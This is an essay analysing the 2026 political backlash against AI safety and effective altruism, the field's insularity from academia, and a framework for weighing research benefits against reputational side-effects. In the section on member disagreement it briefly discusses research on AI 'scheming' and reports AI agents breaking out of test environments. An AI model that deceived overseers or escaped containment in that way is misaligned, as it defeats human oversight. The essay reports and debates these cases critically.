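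Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included the industry-linked political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of this kind of advocacy, and the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House. But he also found active critics with no known link to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as corporate hype.

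Johnston's method can show that these accounts attacked safety advocates, and roughly when. It is much less able to show how large a part they played in the backlash, because he selected accounts for taking part in it. The rise after 8 September is also ambiguous. If posts about AI of every kind increased tenfold that week, a tenfold increase in attacks on safety advocates would not mean that critics had become more hostile. The timing of posts also can't establish whether the campaign was coordinated, which is Johnston's question, because people who read the same alarming news and dislike the same proposals will post similar things on the same day without anyone organising them.

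He isn't a neutral observer, since he runs the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, and he regards the backlash as an attempt to prevent regulation. But he concedes that groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism like any other powerful interest. He concludes that the accusation of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", a modest claim that the named accounts support well.

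### Where the attackers found their material

Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He was later convicted of fraud and sentenced to 25 years in prison. He had led one of Anthropic's early funding rounds and given money to AI safety work. The adviser's memo mentions him without connecting him to its other complaints, and most hostile articles about the movement mention him too. This reminds readers that effective altruists once trusted a swindler, though his history has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

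A year after the fraud came to light, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said that he had not been consistently candid with them, and their statement did not mention safety. But two of the directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in five days. People who already distrusted the movement believed that ideologues had nearly wrecked a very valuable company, and this was easier to believe because the board said so little about its reasons.

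The third source of material was money. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, its many grants to safety groups and the investments of Tallinn and Moskovitz in Anthropic are on record. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Stanford Review, presents a network of donors, research groups and political committees as evidence of a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. The funding is relevant in a way that FTX is not, because anyone judging whether twenty organisations agree independently should want to know that one donor funds most of them. But shared funding doesn't show that they are wrong, or that the donor told them what to think.

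The memo also cites Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, and it calls the links between Anthropic and effective altruism "the Anthropic knot". She had told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with that term, and her brother has also denied being a member of the movement. These denials did not protect them from this criticism, and some effective altruists had already complained that the two were less than frank.

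In May 2024, *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) argued that the community's members came from so many countries, professions and financial positions that critics could not easily dismiss it as "insular and exclusive". This was a fair description of the people who worried about AI, but it underestimated how easily an opponent could present the most unusual part of the group as typical.

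### The case against the safety movement

The attacks matter more because there is a serious argument behind them. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March 2026, had made one a year earlier, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue *regulatory capture*. This happens when established companies gain so much influence over their industry's rules that the rules end up protecting them. By September 2026 he was calling the organisations around effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that would hold America back.

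The argument works even if nobody is lying. Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. Anthropic would hardly notice the cost, but a young company with $50 million in revenue would spend two-fifths of that revenue on compliance. Writing the law's details and carrying out the tests would also require people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked at the large labs or at groups that share donors with those labs.

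In the 1980s, the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because the bans increased their own sales. On this view, safety researchers are the Baptists, and their sincerity makes them useful to the companies.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Critics can answer that such thresholds may fall later, and that a regulator, once it exists, will mostly hear from the firms it regulates. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law, partly supports their suspicion, though the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying for weaker rules. Investors in AI companies also helped pay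 for the campaign against regulation, so if money discredits an argument, it discredits that campaign too.

Matthew Petti's article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, is about secrecy and concentrated power. Petti argues that AI companies and the people who fear them share an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence. He borrows the acronym TESCREAL from Émile Torres to refer to a family of futurist philosophies that includes rationalism and effective altruism. If you believe that a single uncontrolled system could end the world, it seems reasonable to let only a few supervised organisations develop the technology. Petti thinks this would give an unaccountable monopoly control of it, stop outsiders from studying what AI can do, and deprive the public of the tools it needs to defend itself against harmful uses.

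Petti's strongest example is the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario by the AI Futures Project. In his summary, the government forces the labs to merge under the president's control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. He doubts several of the claims that lead people to accept such an outcome, including that AI will surpass people at every kind of task, that self-improvement will run out of control, and that intelligence is enough to overcome human institutions.

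Petti's argument depends heavily on these doubts. If superintelligence is impossible, tight control over AI research has large downsides and little benefit. If it is possible and dangerous, Petti still has a point about who should be trusted with it, but letting everyone try to build it is no longer an obvious alternative. Many people in the safety community, including Tegmark's Camp B, share his worry about concentrated power.

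The secrecy that Petti fears did increase in 2026, though mostly because of people who disliked the safety movement. In June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber-attacks. A week later it was reported that CAISI had to stop publishing. Treating AI as a matter of national security makes such secrecy easier to justify, so replacing "safety" with "security" may have drawbacks that nobody considered at the time. But the new models were good enough at hacking that the security agencies would have taken an interest whatever the subject was called.

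### Whether another name would have helped

Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, warned advocates not to expect much from the word "security". He imagines Paul, the head of AI security, asking Congress to restrict open-source models because people might lose control of them. Legislators would soon notice that Paul looks a lot like Saul, the head of AI safety, who had been saying the same thing for years, and Paul would have to explain what had changed.

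The events of September fit this prediction. Coxon never used the word "safety" in his seven posts, and his job had been to make models more capable, yet his resignation set off a campaign against AI safety and effective altruism. METR has no "safety" in its name either. The administration also had reasons to oppose a slowdown under any name. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, mentions competition with China and the fear that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI had been holding up.

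However, opponents had reasons to target effective altruism, as the Pentagon's slogan did. Few voters know the movement, and it is associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, shrimp welfare and a membership that is 70 per cent left-leaning. A slogan against product testing would have been much weaker. Some people who have no wish to protect AI companies are also hostile to the movement. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, attacked it from the left, the second as a philosophy that helped Silicon Valley's rich to justify their wealth. Williams's complaint, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), is nearly the opposite of Sacks's.

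The community's ties therefore seem to have done more harm than the word "safety". A field with the same findings but other donors and founders would have been harder to ridicule, though it would still have faced Sacks's economic argument and the administration's opposition.

It is unclear how much the ridicule achieved. Johnston thinks the campaign was working in many ways, and points to politicians who repeated its attacks. But Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after the campaign began, in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown. Coxon's warning was spreading at the same time, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the attacks. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch effective altruism, replied to the White House in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't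 understand it* (Singer, 2026) that most people who are familiar with the movement's ideas support them. That doesn't show whether the slogan worked, because it was aimed at people unfamiliar with the movement, and those who take the trouble to learn about a movement are more likely to be sympathetic to it.

The harm is easier to see in access to Republican officials. Some months before the memo, Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it, and one of them told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. They also thought that Anthropic employed too many liberals, and changing its vocabulary would not solve that problem.

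Republicans can be quite receptive to AI safety when they come to it through another concern, such as child safety. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Texas had just passed a law to protect children from harmful uses of AI, and the moratorium would have undone it. Paxton could object for that reason without having an opinion about superintelligence or the people who worry about it.

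## Academic researchers who keep their distance from the field

Angela Paxton could help AI safety without dealing with the people who work on it. Researchers can't work that separately, because science depends on them reading, refereeing and criticizing one another's work. If the community's reputation discourages other scientists from engaging with its research, its members may never find out what they missed.

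David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the AI publication Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". In the same article, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her subject, interpretability, is one of the most popular in AI safety, so academics in her area probably objected more to the community than to the topic. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so one of the community's biggest donors was paying for this criticism of it.

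### A separate world of research

The safety community got around academic indifference by building its own ways to train people, pay them and publish their work. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not submitting papers to machine-learning conferences. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

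Newcomers to the field need to know people. The Alignment Forum admits only those who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he chose people for his new group, Dovetail, he had to vet every stranger, whereas taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier". An able researcher whom nobody knows can lose a place this way even if no one has judged their work to be worse.

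Krueger wrote that some established researchers who read LessWrong place its writers at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident. Specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored their conferences and reinvented their methods.

### How the community passes on its ideas

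Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community sustains itself by examining four kinds of activity: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a group reading *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, and decides to pursue a career reducing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The people who influenced the student's choice of career now also influence which questions the student thinks are worth asking.

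Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They expected its influence to last because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into the community. She asked her co-authors then why the study would matter if the whole community dissolved a year later. Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light, but by 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever.

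This explains how ideas spread through the community, but not whether they spread too easily. Medical students also join societies, read recommended books, take careers advice and compete for prizes. To show that AI safety is unusually uniform, someone would have to compare it with another field. Ahmed is also a critic of the community, and made the charge of distraction herself when she spoke to Hendrix. She has since interviewed people, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced that she would present her first findings in a talk.

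Not all academics keep their distance. Bankman-Fried's fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off from teaching, and according to Ahmed they thought of this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what ideas lay behind it. She and her colleagues also saw forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. People understandably hide an association that might count against them, but an academic who finds out later has more reason to be suspicious than before.

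### How much members disagree

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study of the field's strategy. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but there was more opposition to such views than McLean had expected. When asked about the community's biggest mistakes, the experts most often complained of too much theoretical argument and too much insularity, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Richard Ngo answered that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as deliberately pursuing power.

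Seventeen people can't represent a whole field, and McLean probably brought out more disagreement than usual by asking them to give their own opinions rather than defer to others. Still, prominent members evidently feel free to criticise the community, including for being closed.

Shared beliefs may do more harm when the evidence is ambiguous. A 2025 paper quoted in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when a small circle of scientists were too ready to see what they hoped for. It points out that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that they had long argued that AGI could be near. The critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence of it. AI agents have since broken out of test environments at two companies, so misbehaviour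 is no longer hypothetical, but it is still a matter of interpretation whether a model meant to deceive anyone. People who study animal behaviour have long experience of that problem, and AI safety would benefit from more of them.

### Safety research outside the community

Much research on AI safety doesn't depend on the community's beliefs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. Some of it aimed to improve adversarial robustness, which means making a system hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. They argue that tying the field to predictions of extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt those predictions against safety measures in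 general.

The review's sample favours its conclusion, because it consists mostly of peer-reviewed papers and will largely miss the forum posts and preprints in which the community publishes much of its work. A paper's topic also doesn't reveal why someone wrote it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its example, but Amodei, who co-wrote it, was worried about much more than that. The review shows that a researcher can do useful safety work without sharing the community's fears, but not how common this is among safety researchers.

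AI ethics researchers have the most obvious reason of any academics to take part in AI safety research, since they also study harm from AI. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers and found that most links joined people in the same group. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, since a few prolific people hold most scientific networks together.

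Another of their results is better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. That is about a fifth fewer, so the two groups are separated, but far from completely.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the two groups write about. They gathered 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including the 383 from their earlier review. A program turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar two lists, *a* and *b*, were by the cosine of the angle between them,

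cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two literatures have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. That would probably have changed the ethics papers too, so I doubt it is the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that safety researchers now study chatbots used by millions of people, so they have to write about people. If so, the technology has brought the subjects together without the researchers becoming any friendlier.

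One of the two researchers also read every title and abstract and sorted the papers by the risks they discussed. Ethics and safety researchers both worried about systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but they often had different goals. For example, ethics researchers studying explanations might ask whether a person refused a loan could use an explanation to challenge the decision, while safety researchers wanted to understand, monitor and control the model.

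### What a closed community was good for

The community's defenders have a strong historical argument. For about a decade after Yudkowsky founded his institute, only a handful of established academics took up the subject. Nick Bostrom published his paperclip thought experiment in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's centre for safe AI only in 2016. A young researcher who waited for journals and grant committees to approve might have waited most of those thirteen years. In the community, people who already agreed that the subject mattered could pay one another, criticise one another's drafts and keep working.

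Agreement also saves time. If readers already accept that a model might have aims, a researcher can test whether it hides them without first arguing the point. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the independent safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in frontier AI research. Peer review in computer science is also struggling, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. One Transformer reader doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be any less insular.

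The assumptions that save the most time are often the ones an outsider would question first. Critics of scheming research objected to the step from a model's behaviour to its intentions, not to the speed of the experiments. That step seems obvious to people who already expected such intentions. A closed community was also most useful when outsiders were not interested in the field, but many are interested now.

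### Whether the distance is shrinking

Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Roytburg and Miller found 510 papers on safety or ethics from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, although AI conferences were also growing quickly.

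Several readers told Transformer that its criticism was out of date. One pointed out that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises on LinkedIn to reach people outside the community. Another said that most MATS researchers publish at major conferences, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered academics £15 million in grants but could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. If that is right, a lack of money rather than dislike of the people in the field was keeping some academics out.

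Funding can attract academics to the field but discourage them from criticizing it. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 about why their colleagues were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor who joins for these reasons has a reason not to tell the funder that the whole approach is mistaken. Dan Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blames it on Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them.

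Academics also can't study the companies' strongest models closely, a barrier that has little to do with the community's reputation. Training a comparable model of their own in 2025 would have taken more than 100,000 specialised chips. Companies also decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A sceptical professor on good terms with everyone at the Alignment Forum would still be unable to check such claims.

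### Proposed remedies

Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint sessions for papers co-written by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest benchmarks that test both whether a model treats groups fairly and whether it resists attempts to bypass its rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would start with problems that both sides already work on, since people can improve a benchmark together without agreeing about extinction. They also favour structured debates between opponents. None of these researchers has tested whether such measures increase collaboration. A conference could find out by offering places in joint sessions to a random half of applicants and later counting the collaborations in each half.

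The most detailed proposal, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), sets out a code of eight principles on standards of evidence. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their data and code, report failures, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. They could hold back dangerous or confidential material if they listed what was missing and why. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle.

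To see how far present practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With no cases in a sample of *n*, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval that Navaie used is

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²),

or 27.8 per cent for ten papers. So independent checks are probably uncommon, if the ten papers are typical. Navaie was the only person to classify them, and a larger study with a second reader is still under way. There was also no comparison group, and Navaie acknowledges that replication is uncommon in mainstream AI too, so the result can't show that the community's isolation is to blame.

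Navaie also tested the scoring system on eight papers. The raters' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79. If chance alone would have made them agree on half of the scores, they agreed on about 90 per cent. People can therefore apply the code fairly consistently, but nobody has yet shown that following it makes research more reliable or persuades any sceptics to take part. Navaie has proposed a four-stage programme to validate the code.

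The rule about independent teams seems the most likely to attract outsiders, because sceptical scientists could do paid work in the field without believing its predictions. But the main potential funders are the same few donors. To check claims about the most capable models, the scientists would also need the companies to give them access.

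## How the side-effects could be weighed against the research

Scientists who get access to a company's models usually become associated with the company. A scientist who tests the models with the company's permission learns more than an outsider could, but the company can then tell officials that independent scientists test its models. To decide whether the access is worthwhile, the scientist needs some way to compare what they would learn with the reassurance it could give officials.

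### A formula and an example

The total value of a project can be written as

V = D − S + (E₁ × s₁) + (E₂ × s₂) + …

*D* is the direct value of the findings and *S* is the harm from capability spillover. Each *E* is the size of one association effect for the whole field, such as reassuring officials or attracting recruits. *E* is positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. Each *s* is the share of that effect due to this project. Every term is a difference from what would have happened otherwise. If another team would have published the same findings six months later, *D* and *S* cover only those six months.

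Suppose the field publishes 4,000 papers a year, and one of them has a direct value of 10 points and a spillover cost of 4. If it has an average share of every association effect, the sums might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Association effect | Whole field | This paper (1/4,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials trust AI companies too much | −12,000 | −3 |
| Able people take jobs making AI more capable | −6,000 | −1.5 |
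| Other scientists stay away | −2,000 | −0.5 |
| Officials take the danger seriously | +8,000 | +2 |
| Total | −12,000 | −3 |

The paper is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points before association effects and 3 points after them, so it is worth writing. Association effects do 12,000 points of harm in total, so the paper would do net harm if its share of them were more than 1/2,000, which is twice the average. A paper by a famous team at a frontier lab, with a press release, could easily exceed that. With a share of 1/1,000, it would do 6 points of net harm.

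The answer is sensitive to the estimates. If false reassurance does 24,000 points of harm instead of 12,000, the average paper is worth zero points. If the benefit of alerting officials is 20,000 points instead of 8,000, the association effects cancel out, and even the famous team's paper is worth 6 points. Nobody knows these quantities to within a factor of two. Ryan Greenblatt's guess about how much effective altruists at OpenAI had sped up AI spanned a factor of six.

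The formula is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two researchers may agree that safety teams make AI companies look responsible, but disagree about whether one more paper makes any difference. The break-even share is also easier to think about than the total. A researcher can't say how many points of false reassurance the field produces, but may have a good idea whether officials and journalists will give this project more than twice the usual attention.

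### Why one project's share looks negligible

A paper's three points of harm by association are worth counting even though they are tiny beside the field's 12,000, because the paper's direct value of 10 points is also tiny beside the field's 40,000. If all 4,000 research teams counted their small benefits and ignored their small harms by association, they would think they were doing 24,000 points of good in total when they were doing 12,000.

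In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), the economist Jean Tirole models how a group's reputation can depend on all its members but hardly at all on any one of them. He assumes that outsiders see only part of each member's past behaviour. If they saw all of it, they would judge each person separately and ignore the group, while members whose behaviour was never seen would have no reason to protect the group's reputation.

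In the model, an employer meets a member of the group and offers one of two tasks. The first is more valuable but goes badly wrong if the member cheats. It is worth *H* to the employer if the member is honest and *D′* if not. The second is worth *h* or *d*, where *H* > *h* > *d* > *D′*. If *p* is the chance that the member will cheat, the employer should offer the first task only if

p < (H − h) / ((H − h) + (d − D′)).

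With payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and −12, the limit is 5/20, or 25 per cent.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 have cheated and will do so again, and employers can identify half of them. Employers can't tell the other 150 cheats from the 700 honest members, so the chance that a person with a clean record will cheat is 150/850, or 17.6 per cent, and employers trust people with clean records. If one more member cheats, the chance rises to 17.7 per cent and no employer's decision changes. If 200 more cheat, it rises to 33 per cent, and employers stop trusting anyone in the group, including the 500 people who have never cheated.

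In Tirole's model, a group's bad reputation can also outlast the members who caused it, so that new generations suffer from what he calls the "original sin of their elders". Some members are opportunists, who behave well only if it benefits them. Once they have cheated, they have less reputation left to lose, so they go on cheating. Outsiders can't tell newcomers from these members, so newcomers gain little by being honest. In Tirole's example, one period of good behaviour is not enough to restore trust, though he didn't prove that bad reputations always last longer than good ones. The published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), derives the conditions under which a group can recover.

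Someone who joins the AI safety community in 2026 may have been at school when FTX collapsed, and will still hear about Sam Bankman-Fried. In Tirole's model, honest members of a group help one another by being honest. But the model leaves out one of the main complaints about AI safety, which is that a careful researcher also helps any company that recruits on the field's good name. A good paper can therefore add to both the benefits and the costs in the table.

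### What happened in the chemical industry

Nobody has measured how one AI safety project affects the reputation of the others, but economists have studied a similar problem among chemical companies. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Most people could not tell one chemical company from another, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

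In 1989 the chemical industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all of its members had to adopt. It had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as talking to local residents and preventing pollution. Companies graded their own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

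*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. It compared the share prices of 735 companies that had chemical operations, over the five days after each accident, to the prices expected from the movement of the whole stock market. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. The loss was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards.

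Over the whole period, an average accident lowered the share price of the company responsible by about 1.4 per cent. If that company had twenty competitors of the same size, and each lost 1.1 per cent, together they would lose about sixteen times as much as it did. A manager who thought only of that company's shareholders would ignore most of the loss.

Responsible Care might have reduced this damage by making companies safer or just by improving their public relations. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the first possibility using records of toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. Members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some analyses. King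 and Lenox warned that a programme like this can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

Their comparison has a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this, partly by using the circumstances of a company's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, may lead its owner to join, but doesn't directly make the owner's plant in Louisiana any cleaner. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had a smaller sample and mostly found no difference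 in pollution per employee. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution than that it increased it.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have prevented accidents, though. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different method, which matched similar plants, put the number prevented at only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants. Members had an obvious interest in preventing explosions, which kill their workers and get into the newspapers, while slow pollution is easier to overlook.

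So the programme's better reputation was partly earned. But Barnett and King measured the harm *per accident*, so fewer accidents can't directly explain why each one did less damage to other companies. They suggest the reason was outreach, which included thousands of plant tours by members and millions spent on advertising by the association. Accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry than before, but members were no better protected than non-members from accidents elsewhere. Barnett and King didn't observe the outreach changing anyone's mind, and other things changed in the 1990s too.

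The case suggests that shared blame can be several times larger after a crisis than before it, so a careless remark by a safety researcher probably did more harm in September 2026 than it would have in 2019. It also suggests that a voluntary code can repair a group's reputation without fixing everything the public was worried about, and critics say the same of AI companies' safety policies. Outside inspection may not be enough either. Responsible Care made it compulsory in 2005, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents by 2010. However, serious accidents are rare, so a study can easily miss a moderate improvement.

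The analogy fails in other ways. A trade association has a list of members, but anyone can call their work AI safety. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, which may have little to do with whether a senator trusts a scientist. An accident at one chemical company made all chemical companies look worse, while an accident at an AI company may improve the standing of researchers who had warned about it.

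### Rules for deciding

The usual rule is to judge each project *at the margin*, by the difference it makes given what everyone else is doing. This can go wrong if many people apply it at once. Suppose a lab hires 1,000 safety researchers, each of whom does 5 points of good. By the time it has hired 100, officials have decided that the lab is responsible and dropped a plan for compulsory testing. Dropping the plan does 10,000 points of harm. Later recruits do no further harm, so each can correctly say that taking the job does 5 points of good. Together, the 1,000 researchers do 5,000 points of good and 10,000 points of harm.

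Richard Ngo, who blames alignment researchers for helping to speed up AI, proposes in *What just happened?* that people should act as if they were choosing for a much wider range of people than themselves. He argues that each person's choice helps to set a norm, that others may copy it, and that people who think the same way will probably reach the same decision anyway. He also argues that underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because your actions then matter more than you thought. Someone who followed this rule would be less likely to join a harmful organisation to make it slightly better, or to join a race "because we're the good guys".

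Under Ngo's rule, all 1,000 researchers in the example should refuse. If each recruit had added the same amount of harm, the rule would give the same answer as judging at the margin, because multiplying every term in the formula by 1,000 doesn't change its sign. The two rules differ when the first few people do most of the harm, or when harm appears only once there are many. Ngo compares reasoning at the margin to investing in a stock market bubble and planning to sell just before it bursts. The plan can work, but it depends on what other people do, and most of them have the same plan.

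The drawback of Ngo's rule is that the others may not follow it. A researcher who turns the lab down while 999 others accept gives up 5 points of good and prevents nothing. The rule also leaves unclear who counts as being in a similar position. An interpretability researcher with an offer from Anthropic could be choosing for everyone with such an offer, for every safety researcher or for everyone tempted to work somewhere they distrust, and the answer may differ for each group. Ngo accepts that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, but would rather apply it too often than too rarely.

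Ngo therefore adds the rule that people should state in advance what would change their minds. A researcher joining a lab could write publicly that the job is worth doing as long as the lab doesn't lead the race. If the lab did take the lead, the researcher would either leave or explain why the condition no longer matters. Ngo thinks individuals should do this under their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance the frontier, employees could have responded when Anthropic began advancing it. But people may write conditions too vague to be violated, or keep to a precise one after circumstances have made it pointless.

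*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire for assessing individual papers, though no single answer settles whether the work is useful. Researchers use it to explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk and in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also state whether their approach greatly reduces a system's general capability or economic usefulness, since companies under competitive pressure may not adopt one that does.

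In the comments on Scholl's post about the term "safetywashing", Hendrycks recommended the questionnaire as a remedy. One reader compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, after deciding what they want to do. The reader argued that the questionnaire could produce more safetywashing, because researchers can describe some situation in which almost any AI paper would save lives. Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims privately to funders, and that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to dispute. The employee suggested requiring the questionnaire only when researchers seek AI safety funding for a paper or claim that it is about safety.

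These questions are mainly about *D* and *S*. A form could also cover association effects by including questions about who is likely to cite the project as a reason to trust a company, and whether the researchers would still do the work if they couldn't call it safety research.

### What can go wrong with the sums

All of these methods require guesses about a world in which the project, or the field, did not exist. Some of the guesses are about effects so indirect that it is unclear whether they are good or bad. In the discussion of Scholl's post, someone defended indirect benefits by citing a billionaire who had started a cryptocurrency exchange and was funding AI safety research. The exchange, FTX, later collapsed, and the billionaire's money became one of the best-known reasons for distrusting the field.

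Ngo thinks nobody can reliably calculate whether the research's benefits outweigh its side-effects. He prefers to ask whether people tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend, and whether they admit it when they do. This avoids the calculation, but we still need to know roughly what people caused before blaming them for it.

People also have motives to prefer a particular answer. A researcher with an attractive job offer can think of a plausible scenario in which accepting it prevents a catastrophe. A critic who has turned down such jobs, or built a reputation by attacking the labs, has a motive to believe that associating with them does enormous harm. One check is to apply the same numbers to a project you dislike. If a rival group's paper would fail the test and yours would pass, and the only difference is your opinion of the people, the numbers probably need to change. Writing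 the numbers down before a job offer arrives also helps.

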